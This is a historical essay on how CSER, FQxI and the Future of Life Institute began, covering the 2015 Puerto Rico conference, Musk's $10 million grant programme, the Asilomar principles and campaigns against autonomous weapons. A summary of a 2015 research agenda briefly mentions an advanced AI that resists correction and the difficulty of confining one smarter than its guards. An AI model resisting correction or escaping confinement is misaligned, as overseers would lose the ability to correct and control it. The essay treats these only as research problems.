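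The three founders gave a joint public lecture in Cambridge in February 2014, which the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* announced as an outline of humanity's greatest challenge. A year later CSER began a monthly seminar, whose first subject was biology. Researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the number of people a pandemic might kill. He concluded that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths, and he thought the research too dangerous even if his figure was a thousand times too high. Derek Smith, who co-wrote one of the H5N1 studies, replied that the experiments showed which mutations mattered and whether vaccines would still work, which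 helped governments decide whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural outbreak. The debate was a good example of what such a centre could do, because both speakers were experts who disagreed about a real experiment.

By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors to hire three postdoctoral researchers, who were to start by the summer of 2015, three years after the website went up. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, including Price's work, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. The foundation draws on the fortune of the investor John Templeton. SFF, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, had given CSER a little over $200,000 by June 2022.

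CSER had about 20 researchers in 2018. A team of that size would normally cost well over $1 million a year, so most of its money must have come from people other than Tallinn. In 2023 Cambridge brought CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Price had been academic director, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Price has retired from his chair after nine years, according to *Huw Price* (Pearls and Irritations, 2024). CSER has continued to operate since the closure of FHI, the older and better-funded centre that helped start it.

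### The Foundational Questions Institute

Before they turned to AI, Tegmark and Aguirre founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in 2005 to fund research on basic questions in physics and cosmology that ordinary funders considered too speculative. They also collaborated as scientists, and in 2010 they proposed an interpretation of quantum mechanics based on an infinite universe.

FQxI's first $6.2 million came from the John Templeton Foundation, which aims to reconcile science and religion. Some physicists distrusted the source, but Tegmark said the money came with "no strings attached", and Sean Carroll, a physicist critical of the foundation, was satisfied that FQxI was independent. Later donors included the Fetzer Institute, the Gruber Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which also funded CSER.

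Since 2006 FQxI has made 234 grants in ten rounds, worth $27 million in total, an average of about $115,000 each. A round usually has a theme, such as the nature of time in 2010 or the physics of information in 2013. FQxI also runs essay contests that anyone can enter, with $40,000 in prizes, and has given much smaller grants for meetings. One helped pay for a three-day workshop of eleven physicists at a Warwickshire hotel in 2009, according to its programme, *New Thoughts About The Universe*.

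The two cosmologists therefore knew how to choose a neglected subject, attract proposals and distribute a donor's money without letting the donor choose the results. FLI used a similar method when it began making grants in 2015. The resemblance and the shared founders suggest that FLI copied FQxI, and the two organisations' mission statements support this inference. FQxI's aim is to "catalyze, support, and disseminate research", and FLI's original aim was "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life".

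FQxI's conferences may have mattered more than its grants. Its third international conference, on the nature of time, ran from 27 August to 1 September 2011, starting on a chartered ship from Bergen in Norway and continuing in Copenhagen. Price, Tegmark and Aguirre were on the organising committee, and a draft programme lists Price on a panel on the afternoon the ship arrived. *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), a physicist's blog post from Copenhagen, mentions Tallinn among the attendees, along with a few others interested in AI.

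Neither Price nor Hebden names the conference to which Price and Tallinn were travelling by taxi, but it was almost certainly this one, because the city, season and people match. If so, Tegmark and Aguirre helped organise the event where CSER began, more than two years before they founded FLI. The blogger doubted that mixing physicists with psychologists and biologists does much to solve any particular problem, because they use the same words for different things. She thought such meetings were mainly good for bringing interesting people together, as this one did.

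### Five founders

Tallinn attended another FQxI conference in January 2014. On its last full day, Tegmark moderated a panel on how "big-picture science thinking" could help society, and FQxI's programme lists Tallinn as the first panellist. Tegmark and Tallinn founded FLI two months later.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while the institute's own *Our history* dates both the founding and the public launch to May. Both can be right if the founders set up the organisation in March and announced it in May.

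Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became president. He had made his name by using the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang to measure the universe precisely. His interest in catastrophe predated his interest in AI, and he had campaigned for nuclear disarmament as a schoolboy in Stockholm. Aguirre, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked on the early universe and the formation of galaxies. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a doctoral student in psychology at Boston University. Tallinn, the fifth founder, was the only wealthy member of the group.

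Courses run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian charity that came out of MIRI's circle in 2012, also helped to bring the group together. They lasted several days and taught people to reason and plan better. In an endorsement for the centre, Tegmark wrote that four of FLI's five founders had attended its courses and that it had been instrumental in creating the institute. People tend to be generous in endorsements, and this one does not make clear whether the courses introduced the founders to one another or to the subject. The courses may explain how Krakovna, who was from outside cosmology, came to work with two cosmologists.

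The evidence for these routes into the field varies. Documents from the time show that Tegmark, Aguirre, Price and Tallinn were in the same network by 2011, so their connection does not depend on anyone's memory. Price described the taxi ride within eighteen months, and Tallinn confirms its effect, but only they know what was said. Tallinn's year of reading is known from his own account to a journalist nearly a decade later, though Yudkowsky also remembers their long talk, and MIRI lists Tallinn as a donor. There is the least public evidence about why Tegmark and Aguirre decided to work on AI after long careers in cosmology.

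In 2012 Tallinn was the only founder of CSER who could pay for a manager and a year of grant applications. He also persuaded Price to take seriously an argument Price already knew. But his part in both organisations is easy to overstate, because he has told his story often and journalists like it. Rees had warned about technology for years, and Tegmark and Aguirre could have started a charity without Tallinn.

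### The 2014 article and the launch at MIT

In April 2014 Tegmark published an article on AI in the *Huffington Post* with Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. A version appeared in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May. The four used *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, as their starting point, and warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be a historic mistake.

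They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged so that it computes better than a human brain. Success in creating AI could therefore be the biggest event in human history, and also the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. The short-term effects would depend on who controlled the technology, and the long-term effects on whether anyone could control it. They complained that hardly anyone studied these questions seriously outside a few small non-profits such as CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

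Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already made most of the article's arguments, but it was new for scientists of this standing to sign them. Russell was a co-author of the field's standard textbook, so critics could no longer claim that only outsiders were worried. Hawking was probably the most famous scientist alive, and *The Independent* put his name in the headline, so many readers thought he had written the article alone. Three of the four authors were physicists, however, and fame in physics doesn't make someone good at predicting how quickly AI will advance. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, made a related objection that November, arguing that people were mistaking recent progress on narrow tasks for progress towards machines with intentions of their own, which he considered very far off.

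FLI launched at MIT on 24 May with an event titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". The actor Alan Alda chaired a discussion among Tallinn, Wilczek, George Church, the geneticist Ting Wu and Andrew McAfee, who studied the economic effects of technology. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported a week later that they had discussed personal genetics, AI and how scientists can promote safe progress. None of the speakers was an AI researcher. The two organisations drew on much the same people, as Tallinn had co-founded both and Church was already an adviser to CSER.

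In 2014, its first year, FLI received $201,329, all in contributions, and spent $22,410, according to its tax return on ProPublica. It paid no salaries.

As an independent charity, FLI could start faster than CSER. It held its launch within about two months of its founding and needed nobody's permission to spend its money. CSER had to find a host within the university, compete for research grants and wait three years for its first researchers. But the two were doing different things, since CSER was hiring researchers and FLI was run by five volunteers with other jobs. At the end of 2014 FLI had $178,919 and had not yet made a grant.

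## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk's gift and the first grant programme

The first large project of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a conference for AI researchers, most of whom had ignored or rejected the argument about AI risk. "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole event.

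### A conference for AI researchers

The invitation came largely from the researchers' own colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included the three founders of DeepMind, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had led the sceptical panel of 2008 and 2009. The other two members were Max Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. FLI's founders and volunteers handled the local arrangements.

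The most contentious subject, a possible intelligence explosion, came late in the programme. The first full day dealt mainly with law, economics and the state of AI research, apart from an overview talk by Russell. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics for later. At four that afternoon, after the participants had spent two long lunch breaks together on the beach, Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke on "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel.

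The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission. They announced the conference only after it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong. Researchers could therefore take the subject seriously, or dismiss it, without the press reporting their views. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell who objected or how many people changed their minds. The best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended. Its *Future of Life Institute — General Support* says that many prominent participants with no previous interest in AI safety seemed to take it more seriously afterwards. However, Open Philanthropy was sympathetic from the start and made AI risk a priority two months after the conference.

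Ilya Sutskever, a participant who was then at Google, founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk and several others in December 2015. FLI used a similar format for its next large AI conference, at Asilomar in 2017.

### The open letter and the research agenda

The conference led to an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of both. The signatories called for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", but did not ask anyone to slow or stop AI development.

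More than 8,600 people signed the letter in 2015, including the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter was mild enough for almost any AI researcher to sign, since even someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could want self-driving cars to be reliable. The signatures therefore show that leading researchers considered AI safety a respectable subject, but not that they expected a catastrophe. That July, FLI helped to organise a more demanding letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the end of the year.

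Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the longer document as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the work into short-term and long-term questions. The short-term questions begin with economics, such as which jobs AI will replace and how governments should respond. Next come law and ethics, including who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and whether countries should ban some autonomous weapons. The rest concern computer science, under four headings:

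- **Verification** asks whether the engineers built the system right. They might prove, for example, that a car's software never exceeds the speed limit.
- **Validity** asks whether they built the right system. A car that always obeys the speed limit may still be dangerous in fog, because nobody included fog in the requirements.
- **Security** means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
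- **Control** means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, so that people can correct their mistakes.

The long-term questions fall under the same four headings but concern much more capable systems. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about the soundness of another as powerful as itself. Validity now includes how a machine could learn what people value. Security includes confining a system that is cleverer than its guards, and control includes designing a machine that, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, does not resist correction.

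This arrangement made the outsiders' concerns look like harder versions of problems that engineers already recognised. Computer scientists could contribute without first accepting Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's whole argument. But it relied on the assumption that progress on the short-term questions would help with the long-term ones. A method for proving things about hand-written software, for instance, may be of little use for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

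### Musk's pledge and the sceptics

Musk, already an adviser to CSER, announced on 15 January that he would give FLI $10 million for research, about fifty times what it had received in all of 2014. He gave the open letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the announcement, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. The letter cannot have been his only reason, since he had compared developing AI to summoning a demon in October 2014, but it allowed FLI to present the gift as support for a scientific consensus.

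The press paid more attention to Musk than to the consensus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* described the donation as an attempt to save the world, "or so he thinks". FLI had kept reporters out of the conference to spare researchers this kind of coverage, but Musk's fame attracted it anyway.

Many AI researchers thought that famous people from other fields were alarming the public about a remote problem. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sceptics also feared that the alarm might turn the public against useful research or distract people from nearer problems such as unemployment. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned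 of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking.

Tegmark agreed that much of the public discussion was misleading. He said the danger with the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would happen. Kumar (2015) quoted him in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI's press release on the grants. On timing, Tegmark and his co-authors had argued that long-term research was worthwhile if the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was more than negligible, and that few researchers could confidently call it negligible. They noted that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and that within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

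The Rutherford example shows that experts can be too pessimistic about a technology, but AI researchers had more often been too optimistic about theirs. A better defence of the programme was that it was cheap and that some of the work would be useful however long human-level AI took. AI's rapid progress since 2015 has considerably weakened Ng's comparison. The complaint about outsiders was partly fair, since Musk and Hawking got most of the headlines, but it was less fair to FLI's conference and letter, in which AI researchers had a large part.

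### How the competition worked

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January, one week after Musk's announcement. It offered about $6 million of his money in a first wave and kept the other $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. Most project grants were to be between $100,000 and $500,000 over up to three years. FLI also offered up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy.

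The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the money to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. Priority went to projects whose results would still matter for AI far beyond existing systems. Reviewers were to rate each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar, taking into account its originality, chance of success and the quality of the team. Applicants did not need academic credentials. The institute also warned against "fishing for money", or relabelling an existing research programme to fit the call. It promised in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) not to fund such proposals, and to stop paying if it had funded one by mistake.

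Selection took just over five months:

1. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary of up to 500 words, or 1,000 for a centre, with a draft budget and a CV.
2. About 300 teams applied, for a total of roughly $100 million. Expert reviewers, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, read the summaries, and FLI invited about the strongest quarter to continue, as Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015).
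3. These teams sent full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and outside experts reviewed them in confidence.
4. A panel met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust budgets. FLI announced the winners on 1 July.
5. The grants began on 1 September, and teams with longer projects had to report each year before receiving more money.

FLI chose 37 teams, about one in eight applicants, and put the total awarded at $7.1 million. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and FLI does not explain the difference there.

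FLI has since described this as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for safe and beneficial AI and, more broadly, as the first academic grant programme in AI safety. The narrower claim is probably correct. Open Philanthropy, which had studied the field before helping to fund the programme, also called it the field's first formal call for proposals, although as a funder it had some interest in saying so. But governments had already paid for decades of research on software verification and computer security, two of the subjects in FLI's call. James Martin and Peter Thiel had also supported work on the dangers of advanced AI for years, though through gifts to particular institutes rather than open competitions. FLI was the first to invite academics in general to compete for money to study the safety of advanced AI.

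### What kinds of project won

Research projects received 32 of the 37 awards, totalling $4.8 million, an average of just under $150,000 each. Four more awards, together worth about $450,000, paid for conferences and education. The remaining award was $1.5 million for an AI policy centre run jointly by FHI and CSER.

Most of the project leaders were university computer scientists. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, president of the main American society for AI research, received $200,000 to study how a learning system can detect situations unlike anything in its training, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help instead of making a confident mistake. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for work on inferring what people value from their behaviour. This is difficult because people often act against their own preferences, and a machine observing a smoker might conclude that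 he wanted to keep smoking. Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons requires.

Organisations founded by outsiders also received substantial funding. The joint centre, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute together received about $2 million, or 30% of the itemised awards. MIRI's share included $250,000 for its mathematical work on superintelligence and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project.

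Many winners already had connections to FLI. Russell and Francesca Rossi, the computer scientists who won the two largest project grants, sat on its scientific advisory board. At least 13 of the 37 project leaders had attended the Puerto Rico conference, as its group photograph shows. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and the conference was partly meant to find people to do the research. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or existing AI safety researchers. But FLI kept its outside reviewers anonymous, so the public cannot check how it handled conflicts of interest.

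### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Its programme officer Howie Lempel and a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, had read the first round of applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Lempel and his colleagues also worried that talented academics whose applications failed might lose interest in the subject.

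Another reason was that a condition on Musk's gift required FLI to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. Projects usually asked for the same amount each year, so FLI could use the whole sum only if every project lasted three years. If a quarter of the first year's money went to one-year projects, $500,000 would be left over in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit and could cover the shorter projects. Lempel also persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

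Open Philanthropy was impressed by how quickly FLI had organised the conference and the competition, but it had complaints. It found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from FLI's summary, and noted that FLI was raising money from Open Philanthropy while advising it. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, without explaining this well. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because a 15-page application was too much work for so small a grant.

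Open Philanthropy thought these withdrawals might help explain why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks. It belongs to Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when a network will be wrong. With hindsight, this was the programme's largest gap, because almost all the powerful AI systems that followed used deep learning.

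### What the money achieved

After a year and a half, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, by FLI's own count. These figures are evidence that the teams were active, but they are little evidence of whether AI became safer.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the organisation's staff thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. They rated nine others as promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. They would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, and they thought another eight, by people in effective altruism, might well have gone ahead in some form anyway. About eight of the 37 projects were included because of Open Philanthropy's money. Six of those were going fairly well, and two had made less progress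 than expected.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about projects that were about safety in name only, with researchers continuing the work they would have done anyway. FLI had warned applicants against this, but a reviewer cannot easily detect it in a proposal. Many three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Some grantees also found it hard to plan and hire because FLI funded multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants.

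This assessment has limits as evidence. Much of it consists of judgements by Dewey, who had helped write the research agenda and run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. He had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in his ratings. FLI's staff read the review before publication. Lempel thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

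The effects on other funders may have mattered more than the individual projects. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to the Future of Life Institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the publicity had also influenced a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no direct evidence. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that the White House cited the open letters in its reports on AI.

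### How Musk paid

FLI's tax returns list total contributions of $2.1 million in 2015 and $3.3 million in 2016, and do not show a gift of $10 million. The three-year schedule explains only part of the difference. A first instalment of $2 million from Musk, plus Open Philanthropy's grant of August 2015, would come to almost $3.2 million, over $1 million more than FLI reported from all its donors that year.

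The likely explanation is that much of the money never passed through FLI's accounts. FLI said in its call for proposals that a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large Californian charity, would pay the winners' universities. Any money Musk paid into the fund would therefore appear in the foundation's accounts, not FLI's.

Probably Open Philanthropy gave its money to FLI and Musk paid into the fund, but this is an inference from FLI's spending totals. FLI's annual report gives spending of $2.9 million in 2015, while its tax return shows $1.7 million, so the annual report probably includes grants that the fund paid. Costs other than research grants came to about $300,000, so roughly $1.4 million of the spending on the tax return was probably grants that FLI itself paid. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 would account for most of that.

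It is also unclear which of Musk's accounts the money came from. He more likely gave it personally or through another fund than through his private foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* attributes the whole $10 million to the foundation in 2015, but this is almost certainly wrong. *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* (Coren, 2020) reports that the foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015, or about $6.9 million in total, and had only $57,000 left in 2015.

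Even less information is available about the $4 million that FLI held back for later rounds. FLI awarded $2 million in a second competition in 2018, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Even if Musk paid for all of that, the two competitions would account for only about $8 million of his pledge.

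## New funders and a wider agenda, 2016 to 2020

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second large AI conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. Recipients of FLI's 2015 grants presented their work at a two-day workshop, and a wider group then met for two and a half days. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 attendees. FLI's first grants had included almost no work on deep learning, but two pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, gave talks.

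Five of the seven members of the organising committee were AI researchers. Jaan Tallinn had paid for the whole Puerto Rico conference, but this time he shared the cost with Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas and a research centre at MIT. The outsiders were also well represented. All three founders of the Cambridge centre spoke or sat on panels (CSER, 2017), and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined Dario Amodei and others to discuss what could go wrong with very capable AI. Vitalik Buterin, who later gave FLI far more than Musk had, also attended.

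### Writing the 23 principles

FLI wanted to find out whether the people building AI and the people worried about it could agree on how to manage the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it went about this:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, made a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and merged those that overlapped into a set of principles.
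2. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They wrote several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

Twenty-three principles passed. The high approval threshold favoured statements that hardly anyone could oppose, such as the principle that AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", which gives developers no specific guidance. The threshold also allowed more dissent than one might expect, because all 23 principles could have passed even if the average participant had rejected two of them.

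The first 18 principles cover research culture, safety, privacy, the sharing of wealth and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", address the outsiders' main concerns. Signatories agree to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, and to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Systems that improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

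In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Eight years later, at least 90% of a group that included many leading researchers agreed that the possibility called for strict controls. But this group had accepted invitations to a conference on the subject, so it did not represent the field as a whole. The principles also included no call to refrain from building superintelligence.

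Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed that scientists should not assume an upper limit on AI, but he objected that the wording implied superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted people from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do. He thought nobody would be worse off for having prepared if it never came. This reply does not fully answer Weld's objection, because attention and money spent on the worst case are not available for other problems.

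The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reports 5,720 signatories, nearly a third of them AI or robotics researchers. The signatories include Stephen Hawking, Musk, Bengio and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

### What the principles influenced

California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018 through a resolution, which expresses an opinion and creates no legal duties. Legislators introduced a second resolution on the same principles in June 2023. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as enacted.

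The Asilomar principles' influence on later international principles is harder to establish. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. A month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them. The OECD and Asilomar texts both cover safety, transparency, accountability, human rights and shared prosperity, but this is weak evidence of copying because almost every code of AI ethics from those years covers the same subjects. The OECD's work also came partly from principles for AI research that Japan proposed to the other G7 countries in April 2016, nine months before Asilomar.

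The OECD's principles mention neither superintelligence nor existential risk, so if its experts did borrow from Asilomar, they left out the part that mattered most to FLI's founders. Asilomar is more likely to have influenced the *Beijing AI Principles*, which a group of Chinese universities, institutes and companies issued the same month. Those principles encourage research on the risks of superintelligence, which few other codes of the time mentioned.

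Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, accept that the Asilomar principles helped set the agenda for later codes but think this was harmful. They argue that FLI used the conference to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a moral priority. They also argue that a closed meeting let the people who build AI decide what the public should discuss, and that voluntary principles help companies avoid regulation.

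Their best evidence comes from biology. In 2000 participants at a third Asilomar meeting on biotechnology, including many organisers of the original conferences, decided that the 1975 model no longer worked. Opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and scientists had acquired commercial interests that made self-regulation less credible. The participants wanted future meetings to include a wider range of people. In 2017 FLI revived the Asilomar name for a field in which commercial interests were at least as strong.

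Blue and Hogan are right that the public had no part in choosing the principles, and some of their criticisms of the wording are also good. For example, one principle gives people control over the data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them. Their account of the conference is less reliable. They put attendance at over 1,000. They also describe ways around regulation as one of the main themes, but the session on law was about how to update legal systems and treaties for AI. Its speakers included Romero, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry.

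### From nuclear weapons to autonomous ones

The physicists at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had inherited the nuclear scientists' concern with arms control, and in 2017 and 2018 they campaigned against both nuclear and autonomous weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. FLI had gathered support from 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, and showed a video during the negotiations. No country with nuclear weapons took part, so the treaty has not removed any. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties helped to stigmatise landmines.

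That October FLI gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998. The award is for people who helped prevent a catastrophe without getting credit for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing.

In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it had made with Stuart Russell about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. In the film, an executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and student activists. FLI showed the film in Geneva at a meeting of countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons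 such as blinding lasers. FLI says the film has had more than 100 million views.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, thought the drones plausible but the story misleading, because it depended on governments mass-producing such weapons, terrorists obtaining many of them, and nobody developing a defence. Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Ariel Conn, who managed FLI's communications, replied that arms companies were already developing small attack drones and that defences against swarms were unproven. The war in Ukraine has since given some support to both sides. Cheap drones, mostly under human control, have killed very large numbers of people there, and both armies have used nets and radio jamming as partial defences.

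In mid-2018 FLI published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2015 letter on the same subject had only called on governments to act. More than 5,000 people and organisations have signed the pledge, but FLI cannot enforce it. DeepMind signed it, and in February 2025 its parent company, Google, dropped a separate promise not to develop AI for weapons.

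The physicists' experience with nuclear weapons applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count warheads and monitor the rare materials that go into them, but an autonomous weapon may differ from a remote-controlled drone only in its software, which an army can change overnight. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without starting formal treaty negotiations. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. They were speaking at a forum in New York that FLI co-sponsored with six governments and others.

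FLI's second grant competition, in 2018, covered only artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person), whereas its 2015 call had been broad. Ten teams shared $2 million. FLI was no longer an important source of money for AI safety research because much larger funders had entered the field.

### A soap fortune and a Facebook fortune

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, which supports research in every academic discipline, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The grant was worth about $15 million, roughly twice what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had awarded that year. Huw Price became the centre's academic director. Its executive director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former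 British diplomat, according to FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017).

CSER had spent three years raising enough money to hire its first researchers, so a single award of this size was a great change for Price and his colleagues. It showed that a conventional academic funder now considered the subject respectable. The new centre had a wider remit than CSER, and its researchers studied bias in algorithms, the nature of intelligence, and how novels and films shape expectations of AI. In one project, they built a set of tests from research on animal cognition and invited programmers to submit AI systems for testing. The project began to address a question Price had once put to sceptics, which was whether a machine could match a fish or an early mammal.

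Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz's share of Facebook, which he co-founded. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012, but in 2016 he said publicly that he had come to take the risk from advanced AI much more seriously. That August, Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million, nearly eight times the size of FLI's first grant programme, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers on AI.

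These grants and its support for FHI and MIRI made Open Philanthropy the largest funder of work on AI risk. It could give researchers several years of security, which FLI's yearly instalments had not provided. But many organisations now depended on the opinions of a few people at one grantmaker.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The mathematician Andrew Critch took his doctorate at Berkeley, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and joined MIRI as a researcher in 2015. In 2017 he tried to solve the problem of university bureaucracy by founding the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides free services to university research groups.

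FHI had needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its university account. BERI keeps the donor's money and spends it on a group's behalf, so the university has no grant to process and takes no share for overheads. If a group needs a programmer for six months, BERI hires one and lends them to the group. It can also buy computing time, book flights or pay for a workshop. Early users included Russell's centre at Berkeley, CSER and FHI.

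This arrangement saves researchers time, but a university still controls its own appointments and buildings. BERI could not lift the hiring freeze that Oxford's Philosophy Faculty imposed on FHI in 2020, or stop the institute's closure. BERI still does the same kind of work, and in 2025 it was due to receive about $1.2 million from Tallinn on behalf of three other projects, including a group at Oxford that studies Chinese AI policy.

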